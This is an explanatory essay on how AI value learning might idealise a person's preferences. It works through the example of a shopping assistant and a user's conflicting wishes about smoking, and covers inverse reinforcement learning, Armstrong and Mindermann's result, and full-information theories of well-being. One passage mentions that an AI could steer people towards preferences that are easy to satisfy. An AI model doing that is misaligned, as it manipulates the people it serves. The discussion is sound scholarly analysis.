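# Idealised preferences in AI value learning: choosing the procedure and weighing meta-preferences

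## What it means to idealise a person's preferences

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) in which the system infers what a person wants from evidence, such as their choices and statements, instead of pursuing a goal fixed by a programmer. People's wants are an awkward target because some rest on false beliefs, some conflict with one another, and people have not formed a view on many questions. One response is to serve the preferences the person would have after some improvement, such as getting better information or reflecting for longer. Philosophers call this idealisation and first developed it for theories of well-being. Different improvements lead to different preferences, so anyone who proposes idealisation has to say which improvement they mean.

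Ruth, a hypothetical user, lets an AI assistant do her shopping. On most Fridays she adds a packet of cigarettes to the order, but she has also told the assistant that she wants to give up smoking altogether. The one time she thought it through with some care, she decided to stop smoking alone in the evenings but keep the cigarette she shares with her brother when he visits, because it is about the only time the two of them talk. The assistant has a record of all three preferences. It could buy the cigarettes whenever she orders them, refuse to buy them, or buy them only in the weeks when her brother visits. Which preference should it act on?

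In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* said the company revised its guidance partly because models need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. But intentions and values can differ. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things a machine might serve: instructions, intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, objective interests, and moral values. Behaviour is the easiest to observe, but Gabriel thinks it has little authority by itself. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply, and people who have had little adapt by wanting less. Informed preferences avoid many of these errors, but identifying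 them requires the designer to apply a corrective filter to people's actual choices, and observing behaviour cannot supply that filter.

### The vocabulary

A person's *actual preferences* are what they want now, before any improvement, as their choices, statements or present thinking show. Ruth's Friday order is evidence of hers. Her *idealised preferences* are what she would want after a specified improvement, for instance if she knew what one cigarette a month does to the lungs of someone her age. The conclusion she reached in the afternoon is a borderline case, because she does think it, but only after a modest improvement, an hour's thought. An *idealisation procedure* is the rule that leads from actual to idealised preferences. "Sleep on it" is an everyday example, in which your idealised preferences are whatever you still want in the morning.

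An *object-level preference* is about the world or one's own life, as when Ruth wants a cigarette. A *meta-preference* is about one's own preferences or the way they combine, as when she wants not to want the cigarette. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such desires second-order desires. *Full information* is the hypothetical state of knowing, and vividly grasping, every fact relevant to a choice. Someone choosing between two flats usually knows the rents, but with full information they would also know how noisy the neighbours are at two in the morning, as vividly as if they had lain awake there.

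AI safety researchers have added terms for describing one person's preferences. A *partial preference* is a comparison that a person makes within a mental model while holding everything else fixed. For example, someone thinks "I'd rather be rich than poor" and pictures the same life with more money, leaving out the longer hours. *Preference synthesis* means combining many such conflicting preferences into one consistent ranking or a utility function (a numerical score for each outcome). Someone who wants a cheap, central and quiet flat does roughly this when they rank the available flats.

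*Reflective equilibrium* is a method from moral philosophy in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in the field. Suppose a father believes that he should spend the same on each of his children, but also judges it right to pay for a tutor for the one who is struggling at school. He might change the principle to "spend according to need" and then check what the new principle implies elsewhere. Or he might keep the principle and accept that the struggling child gets no tutor, even though that seems wrong to him, which is called *bullet-biting*. Reflection shows *path dependence* when its end point varies with the order in which the person meets arguments, facts or experiences. For example, someone who hears the case for vegetarianism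 before the case for traditional farming may give up meat, but might have kept eating it after hearing them in the opposite order.

### Why idealisation attracts people

Idealisation lets a person be wrong about what to value without assuming that anything is valuable independently of people's attitudes. On one simpler view, Ruth's good is whatever she wants at the moment, so she cannot be mistaken about it, and her sense that afternoon that she was working something out was an illusion. Another view holds that certain things are good for her whatever anyone thinks. She can then be mistaken, but defenders of the view have to explain what sort of fact this is and why she should care about it if she is indifferent to it.

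Three cases show why we might want to idealise a person's preferences. A man takes his new puppy to the park each morning to make it happy. The puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing, and if he knew this he would stop caring about its happiness. A woman prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Athens and Athens to Lisbon, and will pay ten pounds to swap a ticket for one she likes better. Starting with a ticket to Athens, she pays to swap it for Rome, then Lisbon, then Athens again, and ends up thirty pounds poorer. If she noticed, she would want to make her preferences consistent. An office worker enjoys the thought of a colleague failing, but wishes he didn't enjoy it. All three seem to be getting something wrong, judged by what they themselves would think if they knew or noticed more, or by what they already wish.

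*Idealising subjectivism* holds that a thing is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and *because*, that person would favour it after a suitable idealisation. Gabriel gives the example of someone who devotes their life to counting the blades of grass in a field, neglecting health and friendships. Some philosophers hold that reason itself rules out such a worthless end. An idealising subjectivist has to say that if the wish to count grass survives the idealisation, then counting grass is valuable relative to that person. The theory's defenders mostly accept this awkward implication.

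### Evidence of a person's good, or what makes it good

The word "because" in that definition separates two claims that are easy to run together. Suppose a well-informed Ruth would keep the cigarette with her brother. One might take her informed preference as a sign that the shared cigarette is good for her, much as an experienced doctor's opinion is a sign of what is wrong with a patient. Or one might hold that her informed preference is what makes it good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, puts the difference as one between tracking and grounding: desires may track facts about a person's good, or ground them. The two claims can agree about every case and still be different claims. (The wider boundary between subjective and objective theories remains in dispute; Steve Wall proposes, in Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*,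 to draw it by the role a theory gives to attitudes that need no warrant.)

The philosopher David Enoch, whose article "Why Idealize?" Sobel sets out to answer, thinks the grounding claim removes any reason to idealise. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time is independent of what the watch reads, and a good battery helps the watch read correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong, and there would be no point in checking it. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, better information has no error to correct, and a theorist who idealises anyway seems to be adjusting the account to fit answers the theorist already believed on other grounds. Enoch makes an exception for subjectivists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, which he thinks assumes independent values.

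Sobel replies that the desires with authority are those a person forms with an accurate understanding of what an option would be like, and that this gives the subjectivist a reason to idealise without appealing to independent values. Sobel compares this to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has the taster clean their palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order. This is a better test than one spoonful straight after toothpaste, but it still measures only the taster's liking. Sobel also doubts that the procedure is rigged. A theorist who wanted particular answers would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

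This reply seems right about information and acquaintance. But idealisation procedures often also make a person's desires consistent and remove the ones they would rather not have, and the reply gives no obvious reason for doing either.

One can also idealise preferences while rejecting the grounding claim. According to Infante et al. in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that satisfying preferences constitutes well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational. But he treats undistorted preferences as good evidence of well-being, because people usually choose with reasonable beliefs about what will benefit them.

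The two claims have different consequences for a system's designer. If Ruth's idealised preferences are evidence of her good, other evidence can count against them, such as her medical record or how her later years go, and when two procedures give conflicting answers about what is good for her, at least one is wrong. If they constitute her good, there is nothing to check them against, and the designer who picks the procedure is partly deciding what is good for her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the worry that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with the system that is supposed to satisfy them. The constitutive claim makes this worry more serious, because an assistant that alters what Ruth would want on reflection then changes what is good for her, unless the procedure excludes such influences. On the evidential claim, the assistant has instead made her idealised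 preferences a less reliable guide to her good.

### Mistakes about means and conflicts among ends

Most people will let someone else correct their mistakes about how to get what they want. In an example from Infante et al., competing energy suppliers sell households the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It seems safe to call this a mistake, because customers would rather pay less for any given amount of energy, and the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of what customers think of them. Such corrections can still be hard to carry out. People say they want an AI that is right about facts, but *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that when they rate its answers, they reward the ones that feel right given what they already believe.

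Other choices have no equivalent of the list of prices. In a field experiment that Infante et al. describe, Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than workers who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when someone fills in a form is a poor reason for them to eat differently a week later, so the choices were irrational in some way. But this does not establish whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the right choice.

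Advocates of what economists call preference purification hope to settle such cases by asking what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante et al. test the idea on an imaginary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit his cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with all those powers added and his feelings unchanged. He knows everything the fruit would do for his health and exactly how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose that these facts, together with everything he cares about, don't determine which is worth more. He still feels drawn to the more prominent dish, and taking it breaks no principle of sound reasoning. If we insisted that a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking rather than uncover one Joe already had.

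The argument depends on that supposition, which will be false for plenty of choices, because many people who had all the facts would find that they did care more about one thing than the other. But a procedure that is meant to always give an answer works only if the supposition is always false. Self-control is also an odd item on the list of powers, because it favours the resolution over the craving, whereas attention, information and cognitive ability help a person towards whatever they are after. Calling Ruth's Friday packet a failure of self-control assumes that her January instruction is what she really wants.

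The three earlier cases fall at different points along this line. The robot puppy is close to a pure mistake about means, since the man wants to make an animal happy and his walks don't do that (though he may find that he wants the company anyway). The traveller must drop at least one of her preferences to be consistent, but consistency doesn't determine which one. Lisbon comes first if she drops Athens over Lisbon, Rome if she drops Lisbon over Rome, and Athens if she drops Rome over Athens. The office worker believes nothing false about his colleague. His desire and his meta-preference against it are both his own, and more facts might not change either one. Gabriel draws on David Hume for the general point that full information and skill in choosing means are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or to others. Idealisation procedures differ in how they treat ends.

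### The choices a specification must make

Anyone who writes down an idealisation procedure for Ruth's assistant has six things to decide.

1. What data to start from. Her orders, her instruction and her afternoon's thinking point in different directions, and the result may depend on which of them goes in.
2. Which errors to correct. She may be wrong about what an occasional cigarette does to her; it is less clear that a craving is an error.
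3. How much weight to give her preferences about her own preferences. Her wish not to want the evening cigarettes could cancel the craving outright, or just count as one more desire alongside it.
4. How to balance principles against judgements about cases. She might believe that she should do nothing to shorten her life, and also judge that the cigarette with her brother is worth it.
5. How far the reflection runs. It could stop after an hour, or go on for years, or extend to the far greater growth in knowledge and character that Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined under the name coherent extrapolated volition.
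6. Whether to act on the result. Even if the assistant could establish that a wiser Ruth would cancel the Friday packet, the Ruth who ordered it has not agreed to that.

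## Choosing what counts as a person's actual preferences

Ruth's Friday orders are choices, her instruction about giving up smoking is a statement, and her afternoon's thinking was a mental comparison. The assistant treats Ruth as a smoker who may have some facts wrong if it starts from the orders, or as a non-smoker who keeps slipping if it starts from the instruction.

### Choices, statements and mental models

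The most explicit method of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. *Revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson developed, assumes that people behave rationally and infers what they prefer from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the AI safety researchers Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept this as a rough guide, but point out that someone who misses a goal within their reach may not have wanted to miss it. They also cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. Taking those choices at face value would imply that a high number makes a bottle of wine worth more, which nobody believes. Choices also don't reveal what people would prefer among options they never had. We can't tell from the orders whether Ruth would still want to smoke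 if her brother gave up first.

The assistant could ask her about that, since people can make statements about anything. But answers have faults of their own. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, list several that survey statisticians know well: respondents tend to agree with whatever the question suggests, favour the first or last item on a list, and skip sensitive questions. Collecting more answers does not remove these biases. People also depart from what they say. Rodemann and colleagues cite a finding by Kirk and colleagues that the preferences people show in conversations with language models differ from the ones they had given in a survey. They propose training AI on explicit axioms where possible, because people are better at laying down rational principles than at following them. That would help the traveller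 who goes round in circles between Lisbon, Rome and Athens, but it would help Ruth less, since no axiom of rational choice forbids or requires smoking.

The comparison Ruth makes in her head is arguably closer to her preference than the order or the instruction, which both express it. But nobody can observe that comparison directly, and a person makes very few such comparisons at any moment. Armstrong notes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that someone absorbed in explaining an idea is not thinking about politics, personal safety or music, although a question would bring their views on any of these to mind. A record of what is in Ruth's head at one moment would leave out most of what she cares about.

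Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that even a powerful learning system cannot infer a person's preferences from their behaviour without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes. A designer therefore cannot make up for the gaps in each kind of evidence just by collecting more behaviour.

### Why behaviour fits opposite goals

The standard technique for inferring goals from behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It looks for a *reward function*, a score for each action in each situation, that would make the observed behaviour a good way to earn a high total. As *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every score leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Extra conditions can remove more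 of the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result from van der Laan and colleagues that the rewards can be determined exactly if there is a known way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. But the technique normally also assumes that the person chooses well, perhaps with random slips, and this may not be true of Ruth.

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which stands for what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which stands for everything that turns wants into behaviour, including bias, forgetfulness and weak will. Together these produce the person's *policy*, *π* = *p*(*R*), which lists what they do in every situation. The AI has to infer *R* from *π*. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the AI already knows the policy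 perfectly, so it could learn nothing more from further observation.

Suppose Ruth faces only one situation, the Friday shop, where she can buy cigarettes or skip them, and she buys them. Here are four descriptions of her.

| Description | Score for buying | Score for skipping | Planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker | 1 | 0 | Take the higher score | Buys |
| Perverse non-smoker | −1 | 0 | Take the lower score | Buys |
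| Woman with no goal | 0 | 0 | Buy, whatever the scores | Buys |
| Would-be quitter | −0.5 | 0.5 | Take the higher score, except during a craving | Buys |

A friend of Ruth's might offer the last description. The other three are versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and they fit her behaviour just as well. An assistant that believed she was a contented smoker would keep buying the cigarettes, and one that believed she was a perverse non-smoker or a would-be quitter would cancel them. One that believed she had no goal would have no reason to do either. Any scores are compatible with what Ruth does, because a planner could ignore them and always buy.

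Hedging does not solve the assistant's problem either. Scores run from −1 to 1, so it can lose at most 2 points by choosing wrongly. Tossing a coin limits its expected loss to 1, whichever action Ruth really favours, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from Everitt and colleagues, who show that whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

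When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. One can make the rule precise by measuring an object's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it (its *Kolmogorov complexity*). The argument that the rule fails to pick out Ruth's real goal goes as follows.

1. Any planner and reward function that fit Ruth can generate her policy, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
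2. The degenerate pairs add almost nothing to the policy. For the contented smoker, give a score of 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else, then add the instruction to take the highest score. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Any sensible pair has a mirror image, made by reversing the sign of every score and having the planner treat each score as its opposite. This takes two minus signs, so the mirror image is about as simple as the original.
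4. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify where Ruth goes wrong and by how much.

The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting that judgements of what is irrational vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and even within one person according to the order of the questions. This suggests that the behaviour alone does not contain the extra detail. The other steps require a reasonable programming language, because someone could always invent a language in which the sensible pair had a one-character name. But step 3 establishes most of the problem without the conjecture. Even if the description of Ruth as a would-be quitter were as simple as any description could be, simplicity would not favour it over the mirror image, in which she wants to smoke.

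Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result with David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The observations have to be combined with a *normative assumption*, their term for a belief about which goals are likely, or about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, that observation alone cannot supply. People make such assumptions about one another all the time. They often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

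A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, thought that the missing assumptions were easy to find. That morning the commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, and they suggested that this one case rules out both the perverse goal and the absence of any goal. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing the right one by hand. The commenter was correct that the result is no reason to give up on inverse reinforcement learning, and Armstrong agreed. But the sandwich example is persuasive because everyone already assumes that people rarely want to be stabbed. There is no such shared assumption to rely on with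 Ruth's cigarettes, because people disagree about whether her craving or her resolution is the mistake.

### Weaker assumptions about how people choose

One option is to replace the assumption of rationality with a weaker one. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before realising they like thrillers most. In one of their models the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that their average loss from not always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out the best action by guessing, at each step, that it is whatever the person did last. If the person's total loss after *T* choices is at most *f*(*T*), the observer's is at most 1 + *f*(*T*).

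However, the observer cannot recover the whole reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any inference method, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices. For example, the choices of someone who settles on thrillers show that they like thrillers most, but not by how much, or whether they prefer comedies to westerns.

The observer can learn more if the person keeps making mistakes in a regular way. In the other model, the person eventually chooses each option *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*βR*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is the option's score and *β* measures how reliably they pick the better option. If *β* is 1 and a viewer with settled tastes picks thrillers three times as often as comedies, thrillers score higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The observer can infer from these frequencies how strong the preferences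 are, and can recover the scores once some convention fixes their total.

This is progress for films, but both models are built on the assumption that people get closer to what is best for them, by their own lights, as they go on choosing. By that standard, a woman who has bought cigarettes every Friday for twenty years has learned that buying them is best. Neither model allows for the possibility that practice has made her worse at getting what she wants, so anyone who believes that about a smoker has to base the belief on something other than these models.

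Another approach is to examine the internal process that led to a person's choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had that pair. She calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants money and is going by the odds, or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, has concluded from his confidence that he has the winning cards, and hopes to flatter him with a big win. These goals are exact opposites, yet calling is a sensible choice under either. But if we could see that her decision came from a calculation about the cards rather than a judgement of Bob's manner, it would seem clear that she wanted the money.

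### Armstrong's starting point

Armstrong's own proposal builds on this idea by starting from partial preferences, the comparisons people make within their mental models. This choice is itself a normative assumption, since a brain scan cannot show that these comparisons, rather than the habits that drive behaviour, are what the person wants. The result about behaviour does not apply to this proposal because two people who act identically can still differ in what they picture and compare.

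*One-step hypothetical preferences* gives the formal version. A mental model contains variables, such as whether Ruth's brother is visiting and whether there are cigarettes in the house. A state assigns values to some of these variables and leaves the rest open. The person's judgement is a function *J* that takes two states and returns a number. The number's sign shows which state the person prefers, and its size is the *weight*, or intensity, of the preference. If Ruth pictures the visit with a shared cigarette (state *A*) and the same visit without one (state *B*), *J*(*A*, *B*) might be 3, and *J*(*B*, *A*) would then be −3. Armstrong admits that the weight is difficult to define. This is a serious gap because any later step that combines the preferences will depend on their weights.

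At any given time, a person isn't thinking about most of their partial preferences, so Armstrong adds *one-step hypotheticals*. These are small imagined interventions, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background, that would get the person to form a mental model and make a judgement within it, whether or not they say it aloud. Each intervention has to be short and the first the person has had in some period, perhaps a week, so that it disturbs them as little as possible. No one could carry out all of these interventions, so the AI would have to estimate how the person would react.

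Some of the questions can be new to the person. One of Armstrong's examples is whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. These "actual" preferences are therefore already slightly idealised, because they include judgements the person has never made. Armstrong describes the method as a first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition.

A person's answers to hypothetical questions will vary with when and how they are asked. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone, at various times and in various words, how much they would pay for a small violin. The average is about 5.5, but the answers differ between morning, midday and evening, and differ again if the question mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. The AI must then decide whether to take the average or treat the evening self as the real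 one, and whether the liking for handmade things is a firm preference or a passing feeling. Armstrong would let the person's meta-preferences help to decide, at the later stage when preferences are combined. He thinks that in practice an AI could ask only one or two such questions before they changed the person's attitude to the violin and tainted any further answers.

Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as how to treat plants if they turned out to be conscious. In ordinary life, the things a person associates with a concept mostly occur together. "Natural" food, for instance, suggests food that is healthy, traditional and produced without much pollution. In a strange enough world, food could have some of these qualities without the others, and it would no longer be clear which of them the person was in favour of. People are also poor at imagining how such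 situations would feel, and often expect success to bring more lasting satisfaction than it would. Giving these answers less weight seems sensible as a default, but the designer imposes this rule, and it applies even to someone who is quite certain. A person who has thought for years about the moral status of possible future minds would have those convictions given less weight because they concern unusual situations.

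Armstrong also discounts answers that people reach after long persuasion. A patient enough persuader can get people to endorse almost anything, and an AI that both asks the questions and acts on the answers could steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Another reason is that long reasoning can combine several preferences into one verdict. Suppose someone has to decide whether ten firefighters should risk a 10% chance of all dying to rescue a medieval relic from a burning cathedral. That person may consider the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the firefighters' ages and the risks that firefighters accept. Armstrong treats the verdict as a bundle of partial preferences tied together by a way of reasoning, not as a partial preference itself. On this view, the assistant should record the pieces of Ruth's afternoon of thought, such as her fear for her lungs and her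 pleasure in talking to her brother, and combine them itself rather than simply record her conclusion.

A commenter on the violin example objected that Armstrong had it backwards, since longer thought usually makes people's opinions more valid. The objection has merit. Armstrong's rule makes more sense as protection against steering by the questioner than as a claim that first reactions are best. Nobody was steering Ruth that afternoon, so she didn't need that protection, and there is a good case for counting her conclusion as evidence alongside the pieces.

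### Whether there are actual preferences to find

Charlie Steiner argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that a person is a physical system and has preferences only relative to some model of that system. Even with complete knowledge of the state of someone's brain, one could infer different preferences by using different models. A designer who claims to have found a person's true values should therefore explain how the procedure models people, why that is a good way to model them, and how it compares with reasonable alternatives. Steiner thinks the model should be chosen by learning how people want to be modelled.

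Armstrong mostly agrees with Steiner, who credits him with several of the ideas. He too writes about constructing a person's preferences rather than discovering them. They differ mainly in emphasis. Armstrong is more willing to build an imperfect model with the tools available, while Steiner wants new methods that could learn the whole structure of the model.

Several models of Ruth are possible, but some are better than others. A model on which she wants to be stabbed is worse than one on which she doesn't. But Steiner's proposal is circular, as he accepts, because the assistant needs a model of Ruth to learn how she wants to be modelled. A designer has to supply the first model, and if it is poor enough, the assistant could misread her objections to it. For example, an assistant that took her orders to be her only real preferences would have no reason to listen when she said that they were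 not.

Steiner's other worry is grounding, the problem of saying what in the world the symbols in a mental model refer to. The part of Alice's decision procedure that seems to stand for her cards must really stand for them if the procedure is to show that she wants money. Armstrong answers with an empirical test, in which a pattern in the brain stands for a feature of the world if knowing the pattern helps to predict the feature. The test need not be exact in ordinary circumstances, because the things a symbol might mean nearly always occur together.

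In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden in this step and in eliciting the partial preferences. Human values appear only at a certain level of description, above biology and below population statistics, and an AI trained purely to predict people will tend to move to a lower level. For example, it might replace the concept "healthy" with a detailed description of someone's organs. Both may favour the same choices today, but with better technology, a person who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, which would not fit the description of the organs. A commenter replied that people learn the values of foreigners well enough, although no two brains encode the world in the same way. Steiner responded that they do so by learning the foreigners' concepts, often by talking to them, and that even people who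 agree about every everyday case can disagree widely about new ones.

### How long a period to count

Even after settling on a model of the person, the designer has to decide what period it covers. A short period gives passing urges too much influence, while a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. One-step hypotheticals reduce the problem, because a question on a Friday evening can remind Ruth of her wish to give up, but they don't remove it. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, Armstrong considers someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to still want apples. No question asked today will reveal the preference for oranges. Armstrong calls this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

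But people's answers change over time for different reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight features of each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks, answers to the same choice changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. Answers changed more when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

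Some participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence, or working out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. Averaging the answers suits random slips but obscures a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices cannot separate these explanations for an individual, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. For Ruth's assistant, that means recording why she placed an order along with the order itself, since she might buy the same packet of cigarettes because she'd had an awful day or because she had decided not to quit after all.

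## Correcting mistakes of fact

Ruth's orders may rest partly on false beliefs. Suppose she thinks that smoking damages only heavy smokers' hearts, so a packet a week does her no serious harm. She is wrong, and if she would stop ordering once she knew the truth, her orders are poor evidence of what she wants. The obvious remedy is to ask what she would want if she knew the facts.

The best-known idealisation procedures all start from this idea, but it is hard to limit idealisation to supplying facts. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how theorists end up adding further requirements. Someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects needs information about the drug. Information doesn't help a person who can't understand it, so the theorist adds the capacity to understand. Someone choosing between two films also needs to know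 how each film would affect them, so the theorist adds experience. Finally, the person has to reason properly from this knowledge and experience to a desire. The resulting idealised person has learned and experienced far more than the actual person whose good is in question.

### Four versions of the informed person

In a 1979 book, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The economist John Harsanyi contrasted the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences. The philosophers Peter Railton, in the 1980s, and Michael Smith, in the 1990s, imagined an improved version of a person advising the actual one. Railton used this idea to define what is good for someone, and Smith used it to define what someone has reason to do.

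| Theory | What it adds to the person | What it reads off |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic, at the times when they could affect the desire | The desires that survive or appear |
| Harsanyi | All the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice | The person's own preferences in that condition |
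| Railton | Complete and vivid knowledge of self and circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless reasoning about means | What the improved person would want the actual person to want |
| Smith | All the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and correct deliberation, which includes making desires fit together | What the improved person would want the actual person to do |

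Brandt's procedure is the only one of these that Ruth could begin to carry out. Whenever she wanted a cigarette, she would picture its effect on her arteries as vividly as she could, repeating this until it no longer changed her craving. Brandt allows only facts and logic, so nobody may tell her that smoking is shameful. He counts the craving as irrational if it fades, but if it persists because it never depended on her beliefs, he has to call it rational, however much she dislikes it.

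Harsanyi might reach a different verdict on the same craving, because he thinks strong emotion can interfere with rational choice. His definition lets the theorist put Ruth in a calm state before asking her anything. Calming her gives her no new information, but it may affect her answer more than all the facts about arteries. Smith's requirement that desires fit together also goes beyond information, since it could remove a desire that rests on no false belief but doesn't fit with the others.

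### Why Railton asks for advice

Asking what the improved person would want for themselves, as Railton could have done, can give the wrong answer because an informed person's situation differs from an uninformed person's. A fully informed Ruth has no wish to ask a doctor about her heart, since she already knows the answer. If the assistant copied that preference, it would cancel an appointment that the actual Ruth needs. Similarly, an informed person who has tasted thousands of wines might want an expensive one. Shemmer points out that the actual person, with an untrained palate, may not enjoy it enough to justify the price.

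Railton asks what the improved person would want the actual person to want in the actual person's circumstances. In his example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make things worse, so he would want the ill Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Smith makes a similar point with a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. A fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. If the real player tried that, he would hit his opponent with the racket, so the rational version would want him to leave the court.

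Asking the improved person for advice doesn't remove every distortion. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes someone whose strongest desire is to die if they ever become less intelligent than they were, an extreme form of a common attitude to dementia. Full information need not remove this desire, so the improved person may share it. If so, they would want to die if they were in the actual person's condition, because for them it would be a severe mental decline, although the actual person has not declined at all.

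The post credits Liz Harman with suggesting two repairs. One is to hold fixed what the desire refers to before improving anyone, so that the improved person wants only to be no less intelligent than the actual person is. The other is to have the improved person reason from the assumption that they are, and always have been, in the actual person's condition, instead of imagining that they decline into it. Either repair seems to deal with the case, but someone has to notice the problem before they can write the repair into a procedure.

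Shemmer finds a larger gap in Railton's account, which sets no standard for the advice. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that reflects John's goals, not what is good for the neighbour. The improved person's goals also differ from the actual person's, so what they want for the actual person could likewise reflect their own goals. An improved person who wants leisure for themselves and hard work for their less informed counterpart may just be spiteful. Railton could require the adviser to be benevolent, but that would make his account circular, because being benevolent means aiming at someone's well-being, which is what he set out to define.

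Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable, and that someone the actual person has reason to trust could in principle see its justification. Suppose the improved person has had a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. They may be glad of it, but they can't justify pressing it on someone who hasn't converted. Of the four readings of Railton that Shemmer considers, only the one based on this requirement gives a coherent and determinate answer, and Shemmer argues that even this one conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, is more optimistic about the adviser, at least as an account of reasons for action, because the adviser stays closely tied to the actual person's psychology.

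The circularity matters less to someone building an assistant than to someone defining well-being. A designer can tell a simulated adviser to be kind to Ruth, in the ordinary sense of the word, and leave the definition to philosophers. The drawback is that the designer's idea of kindness then influences the advice.

### Whether one person could compare every life

Full information about a choice between lives includes what it would be like to live each of them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this requirement makes the approach unworkable, and the philosopher Connie Rosati published a similar argument the following year. In one of Sobel's examples, the informed adviser has to compare all the first kisses a person might have, which requires experiencing each of them. But after the first few, the adviser can't experience the next one as someone who has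 never kissed anyone would.

Making the adviser forget each life before starting the next would solve that problem. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of the debate, calls this the amnesia version and contrasts it with a serial version in which the adviser remembers everything. But an adviser with amnesia never has all the information at once, and its judgements at different times may contradict each other. Some further rule would have to combine them into a verdict.

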